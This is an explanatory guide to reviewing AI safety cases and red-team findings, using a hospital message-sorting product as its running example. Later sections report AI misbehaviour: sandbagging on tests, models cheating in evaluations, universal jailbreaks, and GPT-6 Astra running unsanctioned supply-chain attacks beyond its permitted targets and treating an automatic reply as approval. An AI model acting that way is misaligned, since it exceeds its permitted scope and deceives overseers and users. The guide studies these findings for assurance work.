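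Performance can also change after release even if the software doesn't, which engineers call drift. Patients may start writing about a new infection, or a hospital may introduce a form that changes how they describe symptoms. Updates can also change the system's behaviour suddenly. The safety case should specify which measurements would reveal either problem and who must act on them. One useful measurement is the share of messages that the sorter passes to the nurse, which is normally 3%. A sudden drop to 1% would mean that the model had become more confident, and the target would need to find out whether it had also become more accurate.

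AMLAS is easiest to follow for a company that trained its own model. The target rents one, so it cannot describe the original training data or explain most of the training decisions. It can complete the work on scope, requirements, verification and deployment, and document any examples it supplied. A candid safety case would list the rest as missing and rely more on testing and monitoring.

### Standards for vehicles and health software

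For self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products, the best-known standard for safety cases is UL 4600, from the American standards organisation UL. It requires the company to build a safety case that addresses a long list of topics, or justify leaving one out, and to have somebody independent assess the case, but it sets no maximum accident rate. The company must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements tied to particular claims in the case. For example, a company that claims its vehicle detects cyclists reliably must keep counting the cyclists the vehicle fails to detect on real roads.

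Anyone buying a delivery-robot company should expect it to know UL 4600 well. The message sorter doesn't control a vehicle, so it doesn't need a UL 4600 safety case, but its maker could use the standard's indicators.

In England, DCB0129 is the standard for makers of health software, and DCB0160 is the standard for organisations that deploy it, such as hospitals. DCB0160 requires the deploying organisation to have its own clinical safety officer, hazard log and safety case report. Under both standards the officer must be a registered clinician. NHS guidance suggests rating hazards on a grid of five levels of severity and five of likelihood.

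The sorter's maker and the hospital each need to write a safety case because neither knows enough to write the whole argument. The maker can show how often the model misses an emergency, but it has to assume that a nurse is watching the queue, and only the hospital can show that it has nurses on the rota at four in the morning.

If the target sells in England, the buyer can compare its DCB0129 report with the DCB0160 reports of one or two hospitals, with their consent. Each hospital's report should show that the hospital has put in place everything the target's report assumes. The hospital that uses the product overnight for surgical patients should also list that use in its hazard log. If it doesn't, it has probably never assessed the most dangerous hours in which it uses the product.

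A safety case may follow an old edition of a standard, so the buyer should compare the edition the target cites with the one on the publisher's website.

| Document | Who follows it | Edition to check against |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Developers of machine-learning components | Version 1.1, 2021 |
| UL 4600 | Makers of autonomous products | Third edition, 2023 |
| DCB0129 | Manufacturers of health software used in England | Version 4.2, 2018 |
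| DCB0160 | Health organisations in England that deploy it | Version 3.2, 2018 |

Both NHS standards predate the general use of large language models. They require clinical risk management but don't explain how to test such a model, so a company can comply with DCB0129 and still have weak evidence about its model.

### Arguments about general-purpose models

A developer of general-purpose models cannot list every use in advance, so it needs a different kind of argument than the sorter's maker does. Buhl and colleagues describe three kinds it could use.

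The developer of a fairly weak model can argue that it cannot do serious harm, even if someone tries to make it do so. Experts agree on which capabilities would be dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, and the developer tests whether the model has them. Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case whose aim is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million, but they do not claim that it would be sufficient for a real system.

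This argument fails once a model becomes too capable. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published safety case sketches for a hypothetical model that might be able both to cause a catastrophe and to underperform deliberately on tests. A low score from such a model would not be good evidence that it was harmless.

The developer can then argue that safeguards prevent the harm. These include filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that watch the model's actions, and limits on what the model can access. This argument holds only if the safeguards work against a capable model or a determined user, so it needs evidence from people who have seriously tried to defeat them.

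Alternatively, the developer can argue that the model would not cause the harm even if it could. This argument is the hardest to support, because good behaviour in tests may not continue outside them. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Hilton and Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and their co-authors propose a way to train and judge systems whose work people cannot easily check. A second AI system points out flaws in the first one's answers, and this debate helps people judge those answers. The paper sets out the assumptions behind the argument and the research still needed to make it work.

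An assessment at OpenAI shows the smaller claims that a safety case might rest on. According to thezvi's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026, partly to complement its safety cases. One of them, Apollo Research, is to examine whether training rewarded models for subverting their developers' intentions, whether tests and red-teaming can bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind it. Thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that they have less than the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

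A buyer of a product built on another company's model will mostly see arguments about safeguards. The target will cite the nurse, the rule for doubtful messages and the filters around the model. It can also make a strong argument from inability if it limits what the software can do. The sorter can only write one of three labels, so it cannot give a patient bad advice. That argument no longer holds once the buyer adds a feature that answers patients.

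None of this addresses the sorter's worst hazard, a missed heart attack. Arguments about general-purpose models mostly concern a model that is too capable or has harmful aims, whereas the sorter misses a heart attack because its model is not good enough at the task. The target needs its own evidence of performance, which the developer's safety case cannot replace. Buhl and colleagues' definition of a frontier AI developer excludes companies that build products on other firms' models.

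The target still needs several things that only the model's developer can supply. The most important are:

- the exact version in use, and how much notice the developer gives before changing it;
- test results for text that contains hidden instructions, since patients' messages come from outside the hospital;
- the subjects that the developer's own filters block, because a filter for self-harm could stop the model from labelling a message about an overdose;
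- known tendencies of the model, such as agreeing too readily with its user, which could lead it to accept a patient's remark that the chest pain is probably nothing.

The developer may offer its published safety policy instead of a safety case. Buhl and colleagues explain that this is not a substitute, because a policy covers all of a developer's models, while a safety case concerns one system and must also justify the policy's thresholds. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is such a policy. If the developer won't share anything more specific, the target should record the missing information in its hazard log.

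### OpenAI's guidelines

Developers are still working out what a safety case for their models should contain. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the safety documents it believes companies should require before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases, but OpenAI still regards that as an aspiration because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity.

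OpenAI's technical guidelines have three parts: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes measures such as reviewing training data by hand, tracking whether a model recognises that it is being tested, and keeping tamper-proof records of its actions. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company. A hospital supplier therefore cannot treat a safety case written under them as evidence that the model is safe in its product.

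The rules about people are easier for a buyer to borrow. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese-language report for the news site Wallstreetcn, another staff member must look for flaws in the safety case and write a dissent with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the training run. Auditors must have enough access to check the contents, and the company must be ready to pause every affected run if a newly discovered problem could invalidate the case.

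A target with 20 employees could follow a simple version of this, in which one engineer writes the case, another writes the dissent, and the clinical safety officer can block a release. If a dissent exists, the buyer should ask for it early, since it may contain objections that would otherwise take the buyer's own team weeks to find.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi called the full set of guidelines a good aspirational list that would greatly improve on current practice. He doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, and he distrusted listing risks one by one. His concern applies to any hazard log, because a log contains only the hazards somebody thought of. The safety case for the sorter depends on its log being complete, which nobody can prove.

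By 18 November, OpenAI had described a wider process in which a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before outside customers receive it. Reviewers consider the safeguards as well as the model. During training, when OpenAI is least certain how the model will behave, it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. As access widens, it gives more weight to the model's own behaviour and to controls on the surrounding system. OpenAI said the requirements slow its releases. A company that rents the model should ask which of these reviews covered the version it uses, and whether the reviewers considered medical uses.

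### The dispute over safety cases for frontier AI

Specialists disagree about whether developers of frontier AI are using safety cases properly. Feakins and colleagues, who come from aircraft and nuclear safety, argue that these developers use the term without following enough of the method. In their view, the published work is mostly an attempt to justify releasing a finished model by testing it and finding no serious problem. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash in tests.

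They also object to dividing the argument into separate cases for separate stages, such as a model's initial training, because decisions at one stage affect the hazards at another. They propose that the developer start with the hazardous events and show how it controls each one during development, deployment and later use. In their example of dangerous weapons knowledge, the developer cannot remove every relevant fact from the training data, so it adds training based on human feedback and further safeguards, and records who accepts the remaining risk. That person also has to accept side effects, such as the model becoming more inclined to flatter its users.

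Buhl and colleagues would accept part of this criticism. Their main example is the decision to release a model, but they say that safety cases may also help with earlier decisions, and that in some fields companies begin the case before development and update it throughout. They defend adapting the method because it is flexible. A developer that must argue for an outcome can use whatever evidence suits a new system, whereas a fixed rule for testing may soon be out of date. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, takes a similar approach and tries to establish what a good argument would require, though no one can complete one yet.

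OpenAI's September guidelines partly address the complaint about timing, because they call for a safety case while training is still under way. The complaint about dividing the work still applies, because the guidelines cover only one stage.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has a more basic doubt. According to Feakins and colleagues, he thinks that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. In a sale, for example, an employee who has to produce a document concluding that the product is safe will look for support and may stop looking for problems. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risks throughout development, so the criticism applies to how AI developers have used the method.

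Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners consider them effective, and that critics have long warned that they can give false assurance. A buyer should therefore give the seller no credit merely for having a safety case. The buyer can address Greenblatt's concern by asking for the raw evidence first and having its own engineer write down what that evidence supports before anyone on the team reads the seller's argument.

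The criticism from Feakins and colleagues leads to a different request, for records of decisions that the target made before the product was finished. For example, the buyer could ask why the sorter passes 3% of messages to the nurse. If the engineers tried several thresholds and counted the emergencies that each would have missed, they should have the results. If they chose 3% because the hospitals' nurses could read no more than that, the target still has to show that the threshold is safe.

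## Reviewing the safety case

A safety case can contain all ten parts and still omit the most serious danger. A reviewer therefore looks for reasons its conclusion might be wrong, starting with signs that the company wrote it only to meet a requirement.

### How a safety case becomes paperwork

The best-known failure concerns the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of an independent inquiry led by aviation barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot duct.

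The Nimrod had a safety case, prepared between 2001 and 2005, and Haddon-Cave believed careful work on it would have prevented the accident. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* quotes his explanation that the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as a tick-box exercise. They also had a warning in November 2004, when a duct of the same kind ruptured on another Nimrod.

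Anyone who read the hazard log could have seen a sign that the work was unfinished. According to the extract from the inquiry's report in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", including the fire hazard that destroyed XV230. A candid log will usually have some open hazards, but the contractor was wrong to hand over the work as though it were complete.

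Haddon-Cave found similar problems in many of the Ministry of Defence's other safety cases. He repeated his list of faults in a speech, *Zen and Safety Cases* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). The table applies faults from that list to the message sorter.

| Fault | What the buyer might see |
|---|---|
| Assuming the system is safe | The main evidence is that hospitals rarely complain |
| Writing only to comply | No hazard in the log ever led to a change in the product |
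| Burying the major hazards | One paragraph in 200 pages deals with emergencies labelled routine |
| Outsourcing the work | The consultant who wrote it never watched a nurse work through the queue |
| Leaving out the operators | Nurses don't recognise the procedure in the document |
| Ignoring age | Nobody has checked whether patients' messages have changed since the test |
| Auditing only the process | The auditor confirmed that meetings took place, but not that the controls work |
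| Leaving it on the shelf | The product has changed several times since the last edition |

None of these signs proves that the sorter is dangerous, and a consultant can write a good safety case. But a buyer that sees several of them should set the document aside and start with the raw records. A lack of complaints is particularly weak evidence of safety, because a patient who waited hours for help may never learn that software sorted their message.

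Wilkinson, in a review on the US Chemical Safety Board's website, argues that the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's paper criticising safety cases gives too much weight to the Nimrod disaster and too little to more favourable research. Sujan et al. (2016) compared practice in six British industries and suggested that healthcare might best use safety cases to explain risks, rather than to demonstrate to a regulator that safety is acceptable. Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" for a similar reason, but Feakins and colleagues report that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected the idea. A buyer can still read the target's safety case as an account of what the company knows about its risks.

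### Seven steps of a review

Even honest authors tend to notice the evidence that supports them. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, suggest dividing the work as a court does. The developer argues as strongly as it can that the system is safe and a challenger looks for flaws, so that their opposite biases partly cancel out. In an acquisition the seller has already put the case for the defence, which leaves the buyer's team to prosecute. It can work in seven steps:

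1. Fix the claim and the decision it supports. If the buyer intends to sell the sorter for overnight use after surgery, which the target's claim doesn't cover, the safety case doesn't support that decision, even if everything in it is true.
2. Write a list of ways the system could cause harm before opening the seller's hazard log. Team members should do this separately and then compare their lists. The emergency doctor might think of a relative writing on behalf of an unconscious patient, which an engineer could easily overlook.
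3. Set the rigour that the severity demands. Car engineers set it using much the same three factors that the buyer used to rank the uses. Sorting ordinary messages calls for strong evidence and more than one control, while the use of monthly counts for staffing needs much less.
4. Test each inference by asking whether a claim could be false even if everything beneath it were true. An average wait of four minutes, for instance, doesn't establish that the nurse sees every message within 10.
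5. List the defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence.
6. Weigh the evidence by asking how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false.
7. State what doubt remains, how much harm it could involve and what would reduce it.

The buyer's team writes its own list of hazards before reading the seller's, because people who have just read a long, well-organised list struggle to think of hazards it leaves out.

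### The external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Stephen Barrett, who led the study of confidence, later worked with Bloomfield and other colleagues on *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which reviews a safety case published by Google DeepMind. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its situation.

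The six reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end.

Each reviewer first read the safety case alone and wrote down any doubts. The team then checked its scope and logic, wrote its own description of the system, worked out how the model could cause severe harm, and weighed the evidence. Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify deployment.

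The reviewers found that DeepMind had left several basic matters undefined:

- The purpose: they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on a release or had published it as research.
- Severe harm: they had to supply their own definition, which was losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident.
- The system: it could have meant the model alone or the model with its tools, memory and human supervisors. The reviewers' own description had 11 components, and DeepMind's tests covered only the model.
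- The setting: "internal deployment" could have meant DeepMind or the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees.
- The period of validity: DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable sign that would end it sooner. Some of the abilities that the model supposedly lacked also make a product more useful, so its engineers had reason to improve them.

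An important premise had almost no support. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight prevents all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm, so a model would need exceptional stealth. DeepMind said its evidence was threat modelling and examples, but the reviewers found only a short comparison with human employees. They gave counter-examples in which ordinary controls failed and nobody needed stealth, including the faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024, and trading losses at the American firm Knight Capital.

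The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model lacked exceptional stealth or situational awareness on those particular tasks, but only weak support to the claim that it would lack them in real use. The published material contained no structured hazard log, no targets for reducing risk and no assessment of residual risk. DeepMind listed several defeaters, or reasons the safety argument might fail, but did not estimate the risk from each or explain why it was acceptable.

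The first counter-case was against DeepMind's reliance on behavioural tests, partly because DeepMind had not shown that the model was performing to the best of its ability. The second was against DeepMind's reliance on human oversight, since people miss things when they are tired, hurried or too trusting of a machine. The third was that tests of a product cannot justify a high-risk deployment without evidence about the organisation and processes behind the product.

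The reviewers praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly and releasing its tests, and said the gaps reflected the state of the field. They judged the document by the standard for a real deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended. One of the reviewers, Robin Bloomfield, helped develop their method, Assurance 2.0, so the paper is not an independent test of the method.

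Most of the paper's recommendations suit a buyer. Reviewers should obtain the purpose, definitions, system description and hazard analysis that the safety case depends on, and should judge severity and residual risk themselves before reading the developer's view. After forming their own opinion, they should ask which parts the developer considers weakest. If some evidence must remain confidential, the developer should say that it exists, explain its role and, where possible, show it to trusted reviewers. The paper also recommends looking for signs that people in the company understand the risks, which a buyer can do by interviewing staff who did not write the safety case.

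Four person-months is about twice what one full-time reviewer could provide in an eight-week deal. The message sorter has a narrower purpose, so a buyer should need less time to review it. The buyer can also ask the target questions. The DeepMind reviewers spent part of their effort reconstructing missing material. They wrote that with closer contact, they could have rejected the safety case early and asked for that material first.

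The separate first readings were especially useful for the effort they took. The team's combined notes from that stage already contained many of the problems it later documented, and the more experienced readers found these more easily. The two people who formally weighed the evidence learned from the exercise but could not use its results directly. A buyer with little time should keep the separate readings and shorten the formal weighing.

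### Keeping a list of defeaters

A defeater, meaning a reason that a claim in the safety case may be false, has to be specific enough for the buyer to check. "The engineers saw the 600 test messages before they last adjusted the system" is specific enough, but "the test may be unreliable" is too vague to investigate. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, which fails if there is unexpected turbulence higher up.

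For the message sorter, an early list might include these:

| Defeater | What it challenges | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical staff wrote the test messages, and patients write differently | The evidence for the miss rate | The source of every message, and a test using real ones |
| The test counted emergencies passed to the nurse as successes | The meaning of "missed none" | Separate totals for messages that the sorter labelled and messages that the nurse received |
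| "Emergency" has a narrower meaning in the test than in hospitals | The step from the test to the hospital | Emergency doctors label the same messages again, without seeing the first labels |
| Hospitals take nurses from the queue to clear urgent messages | The claims about both waiting times | Waiting times for both on the busiest days |
| The supplier can change the model without notice | The claim that every new version passes the tests first | The supplier's contract and the release records |
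| The hazard log omits messages that never reach the sorter | The argument that the log is complete | A comparison of messages sent with messages received |

Under Assurance 2.0, a claim with an unresolved defeater counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that relies on it. The reviewer doesn't have to prove the defeater is true. If the target cannot show where its 600 messages came from, the claim about missed emergencies and the top-level claim remain unsupported.

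Evidence can refute a defeater. If the evidence confirms it, the target must change the product or the argument, or someone must assess and accept the remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues recommend prioritizing the defeaters that are most likely to be true, would most damage the argument and are easiest to investigate. For the sorter, the origin of the test messages should come first, because one email may settle it.

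A target that has challenged its own safety case should already have such a list. Gohar and colleagues drew on 46 papers to produce 16 criteria for recording a defeater so that an outsider can check it. The record should include how somebody found the problem, the product version and setting it applies to, the finder's expertise, the limits of any fix and the risk that remains. It should also keep the arguments on each side, including those the company rejected, because the final document doesn't show why people changed their minds. Gohar and colleagues have tried their format in only two case studies and have not yet tested it with users.

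A company that challenges itself seriously will record more doubts than one that never looked for them, so a longer list doesn't necessarily mean a worse product. A buyer should be somewhat suspicious of a list containing only doubts that the company refuted.

### How doubt accumulates

Each part of a safety case may seem convincing even when the case as a whole gives little confidence, because the top-level claim depends on every part being true. If the parts are independent, the probability that all are true is the product of their separate probabilities.

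One small piece of a safety case about cyberattacks claimed that a developer could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven judgments, some about evidence and some about reasoning. Barrett and colleagues calculated that a reviewer would need about 99.3% confidence in each judgment to have 95% confidence in the claim, since 0.993 to the seventh power is about 0.95. With 95% confidence in each judgment, the reviewer would have only about 70% confidence in the claim.

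The message sorter's short safety case has six such parts: its five supporting claims and the argument that the hazard log covers every serious danger. If a reader is 95% confident in each, multiplying the six gives 74% confidence that all are true. A reader who looked at them one at a time might approve all six despite about a one in four chance that at least one was false.

Multiplying the parts' probabilities is correct only if the parts are independent, but they often share causes. A shortage of nurses would delay both urgent and doubtful messages, so the two claims about waiting times tend to fail together. Multiplying their probabilities counts some of the same doubt twice and makes the result too low.

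A simpler method adds the doubts instead. Six doubts of 5% add up to 30%, so confidence in the whole case is at least 70%. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but adding the doubts gives a valid lower bound even if they are not independent.

Multiplying the failure rates of two controls that back each other up can understate the risk that both fail. Suppose an AI that sorts patients' messages would miss 1 in 100 badly written emergencies, and a nurse reading the same messages would also miss 1 in 100. Multiplying gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that both miss the same emergency, but a message that confuses the AI is probably more likely to confuse the nurse too. A seller who multiplies the rates should therefore have evidence that the two controls fail for different reasons.

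Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone can obtain reliable numbers for most of these judgments. They expect 99.3% confidence to be extremely hard to justify for any part of their example, and a full safety case has many more parts. A more thorough case can also score worse, because every additional claim with any doubt lowers the total. Assurance 2.0 lets reviewers adjust the result by hand to compensate, which makes it more subjective. Its developers advise using such probabilities mainly for less critical systems.

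The exercise is still useful for finding the weakest part of an argument. If the buyer's doctor is 60% confident that hospitals read urgent messages soon enough and 95% confident in everything else, the team should spend its next day investigating how quickly hospitals read those messages. The buyer shouldn't rely on the final percentage or accept one from the seller.

### What a test with 600 emergencies can support

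The claim about missed emergencies is unusual because the buyer can calculate how strongly its evidence, a test without a miss, supports it.

If the true miss rate is p and the test messages are independent, the chance of no misses among n emergencies is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually report the 95% upper bound, which is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For a test with no misses, the bound is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

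For 600 emergencies the bound is 3/600, or 5 in 1,000. A sorter that missed 5 in 1,000 would still have about a 5% chance of a perfect result, so the test rules out higher miss rates with reasonable confidence, but not lower ones. Across 20,000 emergencies a year, the result is consistent with up to 100 misses, while the target limit is 20.

Even a sorter that broke the limit would often get a perfect score on this test, as the table shows. The true number may still be much lower than 100, and the claim may well be true.

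| True miss rate | Missed emergencies a year | Chance of no miss in 600 | Chance of no miss in 2,995 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 94% | 74% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 10 | 74% | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 | 55% | 5% |
| 2 in 1,000 | 40 | 30% | 0.2% |
| 5 in 1,000 | 100 | 5% | Almost zero |

The table also shows that a sorter with half the permitted miss rate would pass the target's test 74% of the time, and one with twice the permitted rate would pass 30% of the time. The perfect score is therefore about two and a half times as likely from the better sorter, which makes it useful but far from decisive evidence.

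To support the claim at the 95% level, the sorter would have to handle 2,995 emergencies without a miss. A sorter that misses 1 emergency in 2,000, half the permitted rate, would pass this test only 22% of the time, so a single miss does not show that the claim is false.

A larger test can allow some failures, which makes a good product less likely to fail by chance. If the test used about 17,000 emergencies and allowed up to 10 misses, a sorter that misses emergencies at half the permitted rate would pass roughly three times in four, and a pass would still support the claim at the 95% level. However, 17,000 is most of a year's emergencies. If the buyer cannot wait that long, it can accept a weaker claim, such as fewer than 5 misses per 1,000 emergencies, and reduce the harm from misses with another control, such as faster reading of routine messages.

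The problem is worse for small groups. Even if 60 of the 600 emergencies were in Spanish, twice as many as in the earlier example, a perfect score on those 60 would still give an upper bound of about 5% on the error rate for Spanish emergencies.

These calculations also depend on how the target built the test. If its staff wrote 30 descriptions and reworded each one 20 times, they had 600 messages but far fewer than 600 independent trials. The bound also does not cover attackers, who can keep trying until something works.

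Real messages are the best source for a larger test, as long as the team doesn't use the sorter's labels to select them. Collecting only messages that the sorter marked as emergencies would leave out every emergency it missed. The team should start from patients who turned out to need emergency care, find the messages they sent beforehand, and ask doctors which ones described an emergency. At the sorter's current volume, 2,995 emergencies would take about eight weeks to arrive, so the evaluator will probably need to search older messages. The evaluator should run those through the current version of the sorter, because the original labels may have come from an earlier one.

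### Stating the doubt that remains

A review can't remove every doubt, and some of the doubts that remain can't be credibly quantified. Barrett and colleagues discuss a safety case that relies on monitoring to detect new kinds of attack. If the reviewer doubts the monitoring, someone must estimate the risk from attacks that nobody has yet imagined. Barrett and colleagues suggest emphasizing resilience more in such cases. For hazards missing from the sorter's log, the buyer can ask how quickly a hospital would notice an unfamiliar problem and how quickly it could stop using the sorter.

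Where a number is available, the reviewer should give it to the negotiators with its limits, because "some concerns remain about testing" would give them nothing to act on. A finding on missed emergencies could read: "The test supports a miss rate below 5 in 1,000 for messages like those tested, or up to 100 missed emergencies a year. It does not show that the system meets the claimed limit of 20 a year, and it does not cover patients recovering from surgery. A new test with 2,995 emergencies and no misses would support the claim for the patients it includes."

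The other four claims, about urgent messages, the nurse's queue, outages and new versions, need entries too. The reviewer should record them as unsupported, rather than false, until the target supplies evidence. Barrett and colleagues advise presenting doubt to executives visually where possible, so the team could colour each claim on a one-page diagram to show how well the evidence supports it. None of the five claims currently has enough evidence to be coloured green.

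## Judging red-team findings

The target's test with 600 emergencies measures how the message sorter handles typical messages. A red team searches for the messages it handles worst, so it can find dangers that the test missed. But the summary page of a report with no findings looks the same whether the system is strong or the testers barely tried.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues surveyed the practice and found that the term's scope was unclear. They consider red-teaming valuable, but warn that treating it as a remedy for every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that look protective but do little to reduce risk. A buyer therefore has to judge the testers' methods before judging their findings.

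### What a usable report contains

The least useful reports list harmful prompts that the model refused. For example, a model supplier might report that its model refused 498 of 500 requests for help with weapons or fraud. Patients rarely send such requests. The sorter's job is to label messages, so refusing to process one about an overdose would be a failure.

A usable report contains enough detail for another team to repeat the work. The entries below are invented.

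| Item | Example for the message sorter | What a buyer can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| System | The model's version, the target's instructions to it, the active filters, and the nurse's queue | Whether the testers attacked the product on sale |
| Threat | An outsider plants instructions in text that patients copy into their messages | Which attackers the result covers |
| Testers | Two security testers and an emergency nurse, 120 hours in all, with full knowledge of the filters | Whether their failure to break the system means much |
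| Attempt | One new message, sent once | How many tries lie behind the success rate |
| Success | The sorter labels an emergency as routine | Whether "urgent" labels and refusals counted |
| Grading | Two doctors label each message without seeing the sorter's answer | How many recorded successes are grading errors |
| Findings | All 14, each with its severity, the messages that caused it and how often it recurs | Whether the summary omits the worst |
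| Fixes | Each change, its date, and fresh attempts on the new version | Whether the fault is gone |

Whether a red team breaks a model can depend on how many hours it spends trying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The testers still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested. A team that stopped after an hour could have reported finding no universal jailbreak in the newer model.

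Someone also has to read the transcripts behind the totals, because a recorded success does not always show what the tester meant to measure. AISI wrote in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capability.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, recommends attacking the whole product as a real attacker would, instead of relying only on safety benchmarks for the model. The team starts each project by describing the system, the person they will imitate, the weakness and the possible harm. That person can be an ordinary user with no bad intentions. For the sorter, the whole product includes the form where patients type, the screen where nurses see the queue and the software that carries messages between the two.

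### Reading one result

A buyer can practice judging red-team findings on a well-documented result from September 2026. AISI tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people's systems rely on. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5.

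The institute describes its test conditions in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). The team gave each model a difficult hacking challenge with a list of permitted targets. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet seemed to be available by accident. Everything outside the model was simulated, with other AI models playing the computers and the people. The team wrote 100 scenarios likely to draw out the behaviour and ran each five times. It turned off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, which are designed to block such attacks. AI graders scored the runs, and people checked the grading.

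The 29% covers runs in which Astra tried to deliver malicious code to a project outside the challenge, whether or not the simulated owner accepted it. Some runs hit their length limit before Astra got that far, so the rate might have been higher with a longer limit. GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios.

If a buyer's target uses Astra as an agent, which takes actions through software tools, the product depends on safeguards outside the model, because Astra sometimes ignores the limits of its task when it is stuck. Clearer instructions help but aren't enough. On the ten scenarios that had provoked Astra most in early tests, adding one sentence that ruled out anything not listed cut the attacks from 26 in 50 runs to 4 in 49. Astra also asked for permission in 82% of runs on those ten scenarios, and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated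 this reply as approval. The buyer should therefore find out who, or what, answers when the target's product asks for approval.

The team chose situations that invite an attack, so the test does not show that 29% of customers' sessions would involve one. It also does not show how often OpenAI's classifiers would have stopped an attack. The message sorter has no tools and can write only one of three labels, so even a sorter built on Astra could not create a false identity or send code to anyone. The result also does not show whether the model recognises a heart attack.

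Test conditions can make a system look more or less dangerous than it is. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that, in a later exercise at the institute, GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run. This was easier than a real attack because no security staff were watching, one Windows protection was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. But a larger budget or a human guide could have improved the attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168, which many attackers could afford to pay repeatedly.

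### Why success rates rarely compare

OpenAI's own tests rank the two models the other way round. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one test in which the company gave each model extremely hard hacking problems and planted an easier, forbidden target nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. Both rankings can be correct, because the tests gave the models different opportunities to misbehave, so a seller could truthfully quote either one.

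Even AISI's own figures for Astra differ. In an earlier version of its test, included in the system card, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. AISI then changed the test, largely to make the simulation more realistic, and published the figure of 29.2%.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains that two attack success rates can be compared only if both estimate the same quantity and measure it accurately. It identifies published comparisons that fail each condition.

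One study reported that its new attack succeeded 89% of the time, against 31% for an established one. But the new attack counted as successful if any of 392 responses was harmful, while the old one was judged on a single response. With a 1% chance per response, 392 tries would produce at least one success 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain requests, with no attack technique, to an older model, Llama 2. When they sampled 50 responses to each request at a setting that made the output very random, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once.

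The choice of requests also matters. The researchers examined ten prompts about political activities from another study's set of supposedly harmful prompts, and judged that only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if the model complied. Answering the other nine may have raised the success rate without making anyone less safe.

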